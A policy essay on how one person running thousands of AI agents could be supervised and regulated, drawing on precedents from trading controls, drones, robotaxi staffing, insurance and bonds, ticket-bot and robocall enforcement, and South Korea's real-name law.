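People supervise agents more effectively before the agents start than after. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans its agent presents but only 3% of individual requests. One plan may govern thousands of actions, so an hour working on the instructions that all 5,000 agents share probably helps more than a day reading what they did. Even so, if every agent wrote its own daily plan, the operator would have less than six seconds to review each one.

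### Knight Capital and the market-access rule

Financial firms have dealt with fast, unattended software for longer than almost anyone. On 1 August 2012 the brokerage Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after 45 minutes of unintended trading. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, traces the loss to a technician who copied new code to seven servers and missed the eighth.

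The eighth server still held an old program for splitting a customer's order into smaller ones. The program had once counted the shares it bought and stopped when the order was complete. Knight had since moved the counter without retesting the program, so it now sent orders indefinitely. It produced 4 million trades from 212 customer orders.

Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the firm had not designed those messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. Senior staff then saw shares accumulating in an account with a $2 million limit. No software connected that limit to the orders, and the monitoring tool "relied entirely on human monitoring" and did not display the limits. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which sent more orders through the faulty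 program.

Knight Capital already stood to lose so much of its own money from a trading error that fear of liability could hardly have made it more careful. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reported that the loss pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy. This is a serious problem for the view that the threat of having to pay is enough to produce good supervision.

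Regulation did not prevent the loss either. The SEC had adopted its market-access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in 2010, and it already applied to Knight. The rule requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls that block orders above preset credit or capital limits, added up for each customer and for the firm, and orders that look mistaken because of their price, size or repetition. The broker must manage these controls directly, with narrow exceptions, and its chief executive must certify them every year. The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) explains that a broker may rely on manual checks only when no electronic system is involved in carrying out the trade.

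Knight was the first firm the SEC penalised under the rule. FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026* reports that FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, still finds firms that set unreasonable limits. But these findings do not show how many mistakes the rule has prevented, because blocked orders attract no attention.

A British case shows more clearly how automatic limits work. The *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority describes how a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares in May 2022 but typed the figure into the wrong field, creating an order for $444 billion. A pop-up listed 711 warnings but displayed only the first 18 lines, and the trader overrode every warning that could be overridden. Limits that the trader could not override stopped $255 billion of the order. Later automatic controls suspended most of the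 rest, and the bank sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order 14 minutes after placing it. Citigroup lost $48 million. Staff who should have been monitoring the trades emailed a warning 20 minutes after the cancellation.

The London desk had no firm limit on the total value of a basket of shares, though the equivalent desk in New York had had one since 2013. A fleet of agents would have the same gap if each agent had a sensible cap but nothing limited their total.

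The market-access rule also gives control of the limits to the broker rather than the customer. The operator of a fleet can switch off their own filter when it gets in the way. A provider, bank or platform that enforced a fleet-wide cap would have the broker's role, and the operator could not remove the cap. FINRA has begun to consider AI agents in similar terms. Sidley's *FINRA Issues 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) reports FINRA's suggestion that firms may need new ways to track agents' actions and restrict their access.

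### India's threshold for retail traders

India's rule is closer to the case of one person with a home computer. The market regulator SEBI's circular *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (2025) covers ordinary investors who send orders through software. Every order that an outside vendor's algorithm sends through a broker's programming interface must carry an identifier from the exchange. Investors who write their own programs must register them, through their broker, only if the programs send more than a set number of orders per second.

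The threshold is ten orders per second on each exchange, according to Finsec Law Advisors. Below it, the exchange assigns a generic identifier, according to the broker Ventura. Since 1 April 2026, orders must also come from an internet address the investor has registered. The broker FYERS warns in *What are the new SEBI rules for retail algo trading* that it may reject orders above ten per second, so for some customers the threshold is in effect a limit.

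The hypothetical fleet's million actions, spread evenly over the day, come to 11.6 a second, just over the threshold. If the fleet traded on two exchanges, it would fall below the threshold on both. A rate is still a sensible trigger because it is easy to measure and reflects the speed that makes a person's supervision inadequate.

India also divides responsibility clearly. Its National Stock Exchange (NSE, 2025) tells investors who write their own trading programs that they are responsible for the profit or loss, while the broker is responsible for the risk controls. SEBI, the market regulator, postponed the rules more than once after brokers and vendors asked for more time. The rules have applied in full for only eight months, too short a time to judge whether they have reduced losses.

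### Drones

Section 107.35 of the US Federal Aviation Administration's rules for small drones prohibits one person from flying more than one aircraft at the same time, or acting as pilot in command or visual observer for more than one. The FAA can waive this limit for an applicant who shows that the operation would be safe. Light-show companies have used waivers to fly hundreds or thousands of drones at once. Intel flew 2,066 in California in July 2018.

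Nobody steers those drones individually. Software plans the paths, keeps each aircraft inside a boundary and brings it down if it strays, and the FAA reviews these safeguards when it considers a waiver. The arrangement has mostly worked, but as with a fleet of agents, one mistake can affect many aircraft at once. At a holiday show in Orlando in December 2024, several drones collided and fell, and one badly injured a seven-year-old boy. In a preliminary report, federal investigators pointed to mistakes in setting up the show that affected many aircraft. The FAA suspended the waiver the company had used.

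In August 2025 the FAA proposed new rules, known as Part 108, for drones that fly beyond their operator's sight. The rules would replace the limit on each pilot with limits on each company. A company with a permit could have up to 100 active delivery drones, or 25 for farming or surveying. A larger operation would need a certificate, which brings closer FAA oversight and requires a formal system for managing safety. The company and a named operations supervisor would be responsible.

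This progression seems right for AI agents too. A limit of one agent per person would be easy to understand but would rule out fleets. Under a waiver system, regulators assess whether an operator's safeguards suit the number of machines. If requirements rise with the size of the fleet, regulators don't have to examine everyone who runs ten agents. Drones are easier to regulate, though, because they are physical objects and nobody can add a thousand of them in a minute.

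### Driverless cars

Companies that run driverless taxis employ remote staff who give guidance to cars in difficulty. China's transport ministry issued guidelines in December 2023 that require at least one remote safety officer for every three fully driverless taxis. American rules have generally let companies set the ratio. Cruise, which has since closed its robotaxi business, said in 2023 that it had about one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. Waymo told the US Senate in February 2026 that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43.

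Supervising 5,000 agents would require 1,667 people on duty at China's ratio and 117 at Waymo's. But these ratios do not apply directly to agents, because the right ratio depends on how often a machine needs help and how long the help takes. If every Waymo car were in service, 70 people could attend to each one at most 2.3% of the time. One person supervising 5,000 agents for eight hours a day could give each less than six seconds a day.

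Averages also don't show when many machines need help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, traffic lights went dark and Waymo's cars flooded its remote staff with requests for confirmation. Waymo said that its cars handled more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that the surge created a backlog, and some cars waited in the road and added to the congestion. The ratio of staff to cars that was enough for an ordinary Saturday was too low during the power cut. The failures that Reid and colleagues foresee in systems of many agents include oversight that becomes overloaded before humans can intervene.

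The range from one in three to one in 43 is therefore poor evidence for any particular staffing ratio. The companies use different technology on different streets, so comparing their crash rates would not show the effect of staffing. For a fleet of agents, requiring the agents to pause safely when nobody answers makes more sense than setting the number of people who must be waiting to respond.

### The judgment-proof problem

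In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell explained why people who cannot pay for the harm they cause take too little care. Someone with $100,000 loses the same $100,000 whether they cause $200,000 of harm or $2 million.

The limit on what an operator can lose can greatly distort their decision about how much to spend on preventing harm. Suppose the faulty update has a 10% chance each year of doing $2 million of harm. The expected harm is $200,000 a year, so it would be worth spending up to that much to prevent it. But the operator can lose only $100,000, so their own expected loss is $10,000 a year.

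The automatic stop that limits the harm to about $20,000 reduces the expected harm from $200,000 to about $2,000, so it is worth nearly $198,000 to everyone together. It is worth only about $8,000 to the operator, whose expected loss falls from $10,000 to $2,000. If the stop cost $20,000, the operator would refuse to buy it, although it would prevent almost ten times that much expected harm.

Shavell found that the problem is less severe under negligence than under strict liability. If a court would treat the stop as reasonable care, an operator who installed it would pay nothing even when an update went wrong. The stop would then be worth the full $10,000 to the operator, which is an improvement but still far below $198,000.

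Limited assets also encourage operators to run larger fleets. If a failure of 5,000 agents would already take everything an operator owns, expanding to 10,000 doubles the potential harm to victims without increasing what the operator could lose. Higher damages or fines cannot correct this. The threat of prison could, but prosecutors would usually have to prove more than carelessness.

### What insurers cover

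Insurance could let victims be paid from an insurer's assets, which are much larger than the operator's $100,000, but standard business policies are poorly suited to harm caused by agents. American general liability insurance typically covers injury, damage to physical property, and certain other wrongs such as defamation. It might pay for an agent's false accusation, but usually not for deleted data or a misdirected payment that causes only financial loss.

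Some insurers have been removing coverage for harm from AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm arising from generative AI. One of them applies to the part of the policy that covers defamation. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader "absolute" exclusion for several kinds of professional and management liability. Insurers choose whether to add these exclusions to a policy, so coverage now varies between customers.

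Other companies sell cover specifically for AI. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up founded to insure agents, audits them against its own standard before arranging a policy. In February 2026 ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, announced that it had obtained insurance this way. Such policies mainly serve businesses with products that an auditor can test, and a person with 5,000 home-made agents is a much less attractive customer to insurers.

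The insurers' caution is understandable. They can pay for one company's disaster out of the premiums of thousands of others as long as the disasters are independent, but a fault in a popular model could make thousands of insured fleets go wrong on the same day. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* in 2025 that the industry could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but not 10,000 losses at once from a single provider's mistake.

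### Compulsory insurance

A law could require every operator above a certain size to carry insurance. The premium would have to cover at least the expected harm, before the insurer's costs and profit. For the hypothetical fleet with no safeguards, that harm is $186 per agent a year, with $146 from daily errors and $40 from the risk of a faulty update. Each agent earns $50, so the operator would close the fleet or improve it. With the filter and the automatic stop, the same cover would cost about $15 per agent and the fleet could continue.

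The strongest argument for compulsory insurance is that it makes the operator pay for risks that exceed their assets and rewards the safeguards that prevent harm. But the reward depends on the insurer knowing whether the safeguards work. Shavell's *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance as Solutions to the Judgment-Proof Problem* (2005) shows that compulsory insurance improves care if insurers can observe how careful people are. If they can't, it may make people less careful, because the insurer pays for the harm either way. A fleet of agents is easier to observe than a driver, because an insurer could plant harmful test actions and count how many the filter stops, as long as the operator can't tell which ones are tests.

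An insurance requirement would be harder to enforce for agents than for cars. Nearly every American state requires drivers to have insurance and every car has a number plate, yet the Insurance Research Council estimated that about one driver in seven was uninsured in 2023. Agents have no number plates, so providers or platforms would have to ask for proof of insurance. An operator hiding a fleet would pose as 5,000 people, none of them running anything that requires insurance.

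Compulsory insurance also lets insurers decide who may operate. If they all exclude AI, no one can operate legally. A legislature that wanted honest operators to continue would need a public insurer of last resort, or a state guarantee for losses above a certain amount, as several countries provide for terrorism.

### Bonds and limits on uninsured fleets

A bond is money that the operator sets aside, or that a guarantor promises, for victims to claim. It doesn't depend on insurers, but it ties up capital. A bond that stays the same size regardless of the number of agents does little to restrain a large fleet. California has required companies that test driverless cars to show that they can pay $5 million in damages, however many cars they run. Werbach proposes requiring a bond in the highest tier of registration, but the proposal would need a formula for the size of the bond.

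The obvious formula for a bond multiplies the number of agents by the expected harm from each. At $146 per agent, the hypothetical operator's $100,000 would cover 684 agents. The 90% filter cuts expected harm to $14.60 per agent, so the same money would cover the whole fleet of 5,000. A bond can therefore limit how many agents an uninsured operator may run, and that limit rises as the operator's safeguards improve.

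Basing the bond on a bad day would be safer than basing it on an average year. Without an automatic stop, the faulty update does $400 of harm per agent in a day, so a $100,000 bond would support only 250 agents. The formula should count actions as well as agents, because an operator could otherwise run fewer agents and have each one do more. A new operator, who has no error record, might start with a small allowance that grows as the logs accumulate.

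Such limits would exclude some people who would have done no harm, which was Shavell's objection to requiring minimum assets. A student with $2,000 could run only five agents at a bond of $400 each, while a rich and careless operator could run thousands. Insurance is fairer in this respect because premiums depend on risk, and the student might be able to afford a premium of $15 per agent but not a bond of $400. The best arrangement would probably let operators choose between a bond and insurance, and exempt small fleets with limited permissions from both.

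### Evidence that would settle the question

A trial could measure how many agents one person can supervise. Researchers would give experienced operators fleets of 50, 500 and 5,000 agents in a closed environment and plant harmful actions at realistic rates, perhaps one in 100,000. They would also introduce, without warning, a fault that affected every agent. Some operators would approve individual actions, some would rely on automatic blocking, and some would also have fleet-wide caps and an automatic stop. The trial would have to last for weeks because attention fades, and an hour's test would overstate how well operators perform.

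The hypothetical fleet earns $250,000 and does $730,000 of harm, so safeguards would have to prevent about 66% of ordinary harm for the operator to afford the rest, even before counting the cost of the safeguards. They would also have to limit a shared failure to fewer than 500 harmful acts, because the 500th would exhaust the operator's $100,000. If ordinary operators could meet both conditions with 5,000 agents, there would be little reason to limit the size of fleets that used those safeguards. If they could meet them with 500 agents but not with 5,000, it would be justified to limit fleet size or require a bond that rose with it.

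Insurers are only starting to collect the data needed to tell whether insurance can cover the remainder. Regulators could ask them to report claims per million actions and how often fleets that use the same model fail together. If shared failures are rare or small, private insurers should be able to cover most fleets at a price that operators of well-run fleets can afford. If one bad update regularly causes losses across thousands of customers, private insurance will fail in the cases where victims need it most, and the money will have to come from providers or the state.

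## Do rules against bots stop the people who do harm?

Registration, per-person limits and compulsory insurance all rely on operators to comply, and the obvious objection is that the people who do most of the harm won't. Governments have already tried similar rules on ticket bots, fake reviews, robocalls and anonymous comments, so there is some evidence for testing this objection. It is patchy, because agencies announce the cases they bring but seldom measure the harm before and after.

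### Ticket bots

Ticket sales are a good test of per-person limits, because sellers cap how many tickets each person can buy and brokers get around the cap by posing as many buyers. The Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act of 2016 made this illegal for events at venues with more than 200 seats. Its central provision, as quoted by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, bans circumventing a "security measure, access control system, or other technological control" that enforces a ticket limit.

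The Federal Trade Commission brought its first cases under the Act in January 2021, four years after it passed. The agency accused three New York brokers of buying more than 150,000 tickets with automated software, concealed internet addresses and hundreds of fake Ticketmaster accounts. The penalties that the Department of Justice listed add up to $31.6 million, but the brokers could not pay that much. *FTC brings first-ever cases under the BOTS Act*, from ICPEN, reports that the settlement required only $3.7 million. That is about $25 a ticket, which may have been less than the brokers' profit.

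The FTC brought its next case in August 2025, only the second in nearly a decade, according to the National Consumers League. It sued Key Investment Group, a Maryland broker, over more than 300,000 tickets that resold for an estimated $64 million (Meadowlands Media's *FTC Slaps Ticket Reseller With Lawsuit for Orchestrating Alleged Scalping Ring*). The company allegedly disguised its internet addresses and used SIM boxes, devices that hold many phone cards, to receive the codes that Ticketmaster sends to check new accounts (PYMNTS's *FTC Sues Ticket Reseller Key Investment Group, Alleging Illegal Tactics*). If the FTC is right, this one broker bought twice as many tickets as the three earlier defendants combined. The two cases give no sign that the Act deterred the trade, though they are too few to measure all of it.

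Key Investment Group (2025), which says it has never used bots, argues in its own lawsuit that the FTC's reading makes the Act unconstitutionally vague for brokers like itself. The ban that Frankfurt Kurnit quotes does not mention bots, which supports the FTC's reading. Lawmakers writing rules for AI agents could avoid this argument by prohibiting the evasion of a limit, whether by a person or a program.

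In September 2025 the FTC and seven states also sued Ticketmaster and its parent, Live Nation, partly under the BOTS Act, for allegedly helping brokers exceed the limits (Alston & Bird (2025)). According to PYMNTS, the FTC alleged in its complaint against Key Investment Group that Ticketmaster had noticed brokers with thousands of accounts by 2018, and had warned internally of a "serious negative economic impact" if it enforced its limits more strictly. If true, these allegations suggest that per-person limits can fail even when a platform detects violations, because a platform that earns a fee on every sale, including resales, has little reason to turn away its biggest customers.

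### Disclosure laws and the fake-review rule

Other laws try to prevent deception by requiring bots to be open about what they are, or by banning false identities outright.

| Rule | Applies from | What it covers | Enforcement so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's bot law | 1 July 2019 | Using a bot to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote | Few public cases, if any |
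| FTC rule on fake reviews | 21 October 2024 | Writing, buying or selling reviews by people who do not exist or never used the product; buying fake followers | Warning letters to ten companies in December 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | 2 August 2026 | Providers must design AI systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious | Too early to judge |

California's bot law applies only when the operator intends to deceive, and the operator can avoid liability by disclosing the bot. It would usually not cover a false accusation by one of the hypothetical fleet's agents, because the post sells nothing and concerns no election. A 2025 bill, AB 410, proposed to make bots disclose what they are at the start of a conversation, whatever the operator's intent. A separate law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires a similar notice where users might think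 they are talking to a person. It also lets an injured user sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The older bot law gives victims no such right and leaves enforcement mainly to public officials.

The FTC's fake-review rule carries a much heavier penalty, up to $53,088 per violation at the 2025 rate. If each of 5,000 agents posted one fake review, the operator could in theory owe about $265 million. But an operator with $100,000 couldn't pay the maximum penalty for even two reviews. Enforcement is also tiny compared with the problem. Amazon said it blocked more than 250 million suspected fake reviews in 2023, the year before the rule took effect. Nobody has shown whether the number of fake reviews has fallen since.

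The European duty to disclose falls on the provider, which works well when a company sells a finished chatbot. But an operator who builds a fleet from an open model may count as the provider, and the law then depends on the person hiding the agents to disclose them. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Later amendments postponed other parts of the Act but not this duty.

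Even full compliance would do little to help a victim, because an "AI" label doesn't show who runs the agent or that the same person runs 4,999 others.

### The net-neutrality comments

The public comments on the 2017 repeal of US net neutrality rules show what one person can do when nobody checks identities. New York Attorney General Letitia James found that nearly 18 million of the roughly 22 million comments, or 81%, were fake, as The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality* reported.

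Most of the fakes came from two sources. Broadband for America, a coalition of internet providers and trade groups, paid $4.2 million for a campaign that produced 8.5 million fake comments in favour of repeal, or about 49 cents each. According to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021), the coalition hired companies to collect comments from the public by offering prizes such as gift cards. The companies instead invented responses and attached real people's names without their consent. The Attorney General found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud.

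On the other side, a 19-year-old college student in California used automated software to submit 7.7 million comments under invented names, almost twice the number of genuine comments. This was years before AI agents could have worded every comment differently.

Three of the marketing companies, Fluent, React2Media and Opt-Intelligence, agreed to pay over $4 million in total (The Verge Today), and three more paid $615,000 in 2023. These sums are close to what the campaign cost. The student appears to have faced no penalty. The commission had repealed the rules in December 2017, more than three years before James published her findings.

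Existing law worked against the marketing companies because they were registered businesses with contracts, invoices and money. It was much less useful against the student, who was unpaid and had impersonated nobody real. A limit of one comment per verified person would have stopped the student but might not have stopped the companies, which already had the names of millions of real people and could have offered them gift cards to verify their identities.

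### Caller authentication

Robocalls, automated phone calls that play a recording, are the closest precedent for fleets of agents. One person can place millions of them while showing other people's numbers on caller ID. The United States has fought them with signatures, a registry and penalties, the same remedies that people now propose for agents.

Since June 2021, large American phone companies have had to sign their calls under a set of standards called STIR/SHAKEN. The Federal Communications Commission's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) describes the process. The company where a call starts attaches a signed record of the calling number and a grade. An A means the company knows the customer and knows that the customer has the right to use the number. A B means it knows only the customer, and a C means it can vouch for neither. The company that delivers the call checks the signature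 and can use the grade to decide whether to block the call or label it.

The phone company, not the caller, provides the signature, much as OpenAI, not its customer, signs the requests of ChatGPT's agent. The signature's value depends on the company's honesty.

Five years after the deadline, many calls still arrive unsigned. TransNexus, which sells call-authentication software, publishes monthly figures from hundreds of phone companies. Its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) reports that 54.8% of calls arrived signed, the highest share TransNexus had recorded. The standards work only on internet-based networks, so a call can lose its signature when it crosses older equipment. According to TransNexus' *Comments on STIR/SHAKEN efficacy*, eight organisations that answered an FCC consultation raised this problem, and five complained that callers received A grades they did not deserve.

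In August, robocalls made up 1.6% of calls graded A and 7.8% of calls graded C, so the grades are informative on average. But the ten companies with the highest share of robocalls gave an A to 71% of the calls they signed. The FCC cites an earlier analysis in which the ten worst companies gave an A to 89.4%. A company that earns money from every call can vouch for its customers anyway. Callers can also fool an honest company, for example with SIM boxes. TNS, another vendor, says SIM boxes have weakened trust in the A grade.

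Any system in which AI providers vouch for their customers' agents would have the same problem, but a signature would still help platforms distinguish careful providers' agents from unsigned traffic.

### The registry of phone companies

The FCC also keeps a registry called the Robocall Mitigation Database. Each phone company must file a plan for preventing illegal calls, and other companies may accept its calls only while it is listed. Removing a company from the database therefore cuts off its access to the network, a sanction like the deregistration in Senator Warner's bill.

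For several years the FCC rarely used this power on a large scale. Then in August 2025 it removed 185 companies, and then more than 1,200 in a single day (FCC (2025)). Other companies had two business days to stop taking calls from the removed companies. According to TransNexus' *FCC removes over 1,200 more deficient RMDs* (2025), the two rounds removed about 13.7% of the filings in the database.

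Those figures imply that the database held roughly 10,100 filings before the removals and 8,700 after. By 21 April 2026 the FCC counted 10,872 companies with filings, so the registry seems to have returned to at least its earlier size within eight months. The two counts may not be exactly comparable, and many of the newcomers are surely legitimate. Some of the removed companies may also have corrected their paperwork and returned, since the FCC had removed them for deficient filings without proving that each one carried illegal calls. STI-GA (2026), the industry body that governs the signing system, also reported that FCC orders in 2025 had led to both the loss and the addition of many authorised companies.

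The FCC is worried about companies that return under new names. Since February 2026 a false filing has carried a base fine of $10,000, according to PolicyRisk's *FCC Fines Robocall Filers Up to $10K for Database Shenanigans* (2026). In May the FCC proposed requiring phone companies to check each company that sends them calls and collect its earlier names, a real street address, copies of its leaders' identity documents, and the name of everyone who owns at least 10% of it.

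The FCC admits that these checks are stricter than those it suggested for ordinary customers, partly because there are far fewer phone companies. The database lists fewer than 11,000 companies, while the United States has about 471 million retail phone connections. In a sample that the company ZipDX analysed, 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls and 45 for 90%. If harm from AI agents is as concentrated among a few providers, watching a few dozen lax ones would achieve more than registering every operator.

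Knowing which companies let scam calls through has not been enough to stop the calls. The National Consumer Law Center told the FCC that investigators had repeatedly traced scam calls to a company called SK Teleco and had told the companies that carried its traffic, which went on carrying it. An FCC rule already required those carriers to take reasonable steps against a high volume of illegal calls. The FCC now suspects that some companies skip even basic checks because they want the business.

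### Did robocalls decline?

Judging by estimates from the call-blocking company YouMail, the signing rules have hardly reduced the number of robocalls Americans receive. YouMail's estimate was 58.5 billion in 2019, before the rules, and fell to 45.9 billion in 2020, when the pandemic closed many call centres. Since then it has stayed between about 50 and 55 billion a year, with 52.8 billion in 2024 and 52.5 billion in 2025, according to Telecompetitor's *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing*.

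The months after the removals of August 2025 are a little more encouraging. Robocall volume reached a multi-year low that October, then rose in November and December. In the first half of 2026 it was about 13% lower than a year earlier (YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June* (2026)). By July it was back to 4.35 billion, the highest monthly total in a year and about the same as in July 2025, according to ConsumerAffairs (2026). The removals could have worked until their targets found another way to place calls, but ordinary market fluctuations could also explain the pattern.

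However, Americans' complaints about unwanted calls fell by 48% between the 2021 and 2025 fiscal years, from about 5 million, though they rose between 2024 and 2025 (FTC). In a report to Congress summarised by Orrick (2026), the FTC attributes the decline to enforcement against internet phone companies and suppliers of dialling software.

The two measures count different things. YouMail's count includes appointment reminders and other calls people want, and it classed only 49% of July's calls as telemarketing or suspected scams. Complaints can fall because there are fewer scam calls, because phones now block or label them, or because people have given up complaining. These figures support at most the conclusion that the rules made robocalls somewhat less of a nuisance without driving the callers out of business.

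The older Do Not Call Registry supports the objection that only honest people obey such rules. It covers more than 258 million phone numbers, according to the FTC's *Biennial Report to Congress*, and legitimate telemarketers have to check it before they call. Most of the remaining complaints concern robocalls that would be illegal even without the registry.

### Fines that nobody pays

Fines have worked worst of all. Between 2015 and 2019 the FCC imposed $208 million in penalties for robocalls and similar offences, but the *Wall Street Journal* found that the government had collected only $6,790 of it (Harton, 2019). The *Journal* also found that the authorities had collected some $121 million, or 8%, of the roughly $1.5 billion in penalties imposed since 2004 for breaking the robocall and Do Not Call rules (In Compliance, *Report Says Most Robocall-Related Fines Are Not Being Paid*). According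 to Orrick, violators have paid nearly $400 million since the Do Not Call Registry began, so the authorities can collect when a defendant has money.

Fines do not stop many offenders, some of whom move their money before it can be collected. At a Senate hearing in October 2023, Senator Ben Ray Luján complained that companies dissolve and shift their assets while fines go uncollected (Solomon, 2023, *FCC robocall enforcement does little to stop illegal calls, Senate hears*).

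The FCC also cannot collect a fine itself. It has to refer unpaid fines to the Department of Justice, which decides whether to sue. In June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld this arrangement by eight votes to one in *FCC v. AT&T*, because a defendant who refuses to pay can have a jury trial. Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Decision Elevates DOJ's Role in Future FCC Enforcement Actions* (2026) explains that the court in such a trial considers the case afresh, without deferring to the FCC's findings. If the Department declines to sue, the fine remains unenforceable. An agency that fined fleet operators under a similar statute would need a second agency to sue over each unpaid fine.

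The FCC's largest robocall case shows how differently a fine and a blocking order can work. In three months of 2021, one group made more than five billion calls about car warranties to more than 500 million numbers. The FCC identified the people behind it, two of whom were already banned from telemarketing for life. In 2023 it fined the group $300 million, or about six cents a call if paid in full. Techdirt's *FCC Hits Robocall Scammers With $300 Million Fine* dismissed the penalty as meaningless because so few such fines are collected.

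A year before the fine, the FCC had ordered phone companies to stop carrying the group's traffic. It later reported that calls of this kind had fallen by 99%. The lifetime bans had not worked, but this order did because it bound the companies that carried the calls, and those companies had a business to lose.

The same approach could work against a fleet of agents that depends on one provider or platform. But if the fleet runs on the operator's own machines and acts on hundreds of websites, no company can refuse its traffic the way a phone company can refuse calls.

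### The case against compulsory identification

If registration catches few of the guilty, the burden it puts on everyone else is harder to justify. A tenant who criticises a landlord, or an employee who reports a dangerous product, may speak only if they can stay anonymous. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the US Supreme Court struck down Ohio's ban on anonymous campaign literature, under which Margaret McIntyre had been fined $100 for handing out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. A law that made people register before they could use an agent to write or publish would raise a similar question about anonymous speech.

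Agents also reveal more about their users than ordinary browsing does. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, gives the example of someone who asks an agent for a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. Visits to airline pages reveal little, but anyone who could link the agent's requests to that person would learn about both the medical condition and the job search. Flanagan argues that an agent can often prove it is authorized to do something without revealing who authorized it.

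A register of names is also useful to governments. In Oxmity's *RightsCon Event Report* (2014), a speaker asked the audience to imagine Facebook holding everyone's passport data and the police in some country coming to collect it. Criminals may want the same data. Requiring official papers also shuts out people who have none.

### South Korea's real-name law

South Korea's real-name rules tested most of these concerns. The country first required real names on election-related websites in 2004 (*Real Names and Responsible Speech*), and extended the rule to large websites in July 2007 after a series of celebrity suicides that many people blamed on abusive comments. Users had to prove their identity before posting, usually with a name and resident registration number. Websites could still show nicknames, and most did, but they had to keep the identity data until six months after a post came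 down. The law covered about 35 sites at first and 153 in 2009, when the threshold fell to 100,000 users a day.

The best evidence that the law worked comes from Cho and Kim's *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*, which examined posts from two political forums. On the forum that used nicknames, the share of posts with swear words fell from 5.16% in the 60 days before the law to 3.71% in the 60 days after. In the same months of 2006, the share had risen from 5.95% to 6.68%, so the season does not explain the fall. On the other forum, which already displayed real names, the share hardly changed.

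The effect on individuals is less clear. Among people who had sworn in the month before the law, infrequent posters swore less afterwards, while the heaviest posters swore more. Part of the overall fall may therefore reflect a change in who was posting. Cho and Kim counted swear words and insults, which are a rough stand-in for the defamation and harassment that the law was meant to prevent.

Malicious comments made up 13.9% of the total in 2007, and their share had fallen by only 0.9 percentage points a year later, according to the regulator's own figures, cited in Global Voices' *South Korea* (2012).

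On 23 August 2012 the Constitutional Court of Korea unanimously struck down the law. It accepted that the aim was legitimate but found no evidence that abusive posts had declined significantly. Users had moved to foreign websites and to social networks that the law did not cover. On YouTube they could avoid the identity check by changing their country setting. Foreigners and Koreans living abroad who had no resident registration number could not post at all. The court thought that police could usually trace offenders through internet addresses and other records. It reasoned that offenders who borrowed someone else's computer to avoid being traced could just as easily borrow someone else's registration number.

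The court also objected that the law made websites store identity data for long periods, which increased the risk of leaks and misuse. In 2011 hackers stole the data of about 35 million users of the portal Nate and the social network Cyworld, in a country of 50 million people. *SKorean court ends law requiring real names online* (Lee, 2012) links such breaches to the public's loss of patience with the law. In *Welcoming the Constitutional Court’s Decision against Real Name Registration* (2012), the civic group PSPD called on websites to stop giving user data to investigators.

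The evidence that the law silenced people is weaker than the court implied. On the nickname forum, posts fell from 462 a day to 388 in the three weeks after the law took effect, but the number of people posting barely changed. Over six months both numbers rose, probably because of political news. These counts would not reveal the loss of a few important posts by people with the most to fear.

A Chinese study suggests instead that real-name checks can help. *User Anonymity and Information Quality of Social Media* compared two investment forums that adopted the checks at different times, and found that the quality of information improved on the forum that adopted them first. People who give false tips about shares may be easier to discipline than people who are angry about politics. It's also possible that Chinese users took more care because they feared the state, which is the harm that opponents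 of identification warn about.

### Names held in escrow

Supporters of registration reply that nobody needs to see an operator's name unless something goes wrong. A third party could hold the name in escrow, as Hadfield and colleagues propose, and platforms could require it only for consequential acts.

South Korea's law was already a crude form of escrow, since readers saw nicknames while websites held the real names. It failed partly because of flaws that a better design could fix. It applied to every post, even harmless ones. Each website kept its own records, and the law let investigators request user data through a process that the court itself thought was open to abuse. A better escrow would cover fewer acts, keep names away from the platforms, and require a judge's order to release them.

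American courts have considered such orders in suits against anonymous critics, and many follow *Dendrite International v. Doe*, a 2001 New Jersey decision. The claimant must try to notify the critic, identify the statements at issue and produce evidence for the claim. The court then weighs the strength of the case against the right to speak anonymously. These steps protect critics from companies that only want to unmask them, but they make a court order even less practical for someone who has lost $200.

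Escrow also leaves a difficult choice between storing identity data in many places and storing it in one. Suppose any organisation that holds the data has a 1% chance of a serious breach each year. If 146 websites each hold some, as in South Korea in 2011, there is a 77% chance that at least one has a serious breach in a given year. A single registry would have only a 1% chance, but its breach would expose everyone.

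The bigger difficulty is deciding which acts are consequential enough for the escrow to cover. In the hypothetical fleet, a payment clearly qualifies, and deleting somebody's files probably does too. Defenders of anonymity want to protect the publishing of posts, but a false accusation may do more damage than a $200 error. Including speech in the escrow would repeat much of South Korea's mistake, but the escrow would not help victims of false accusations if speech were exempt.

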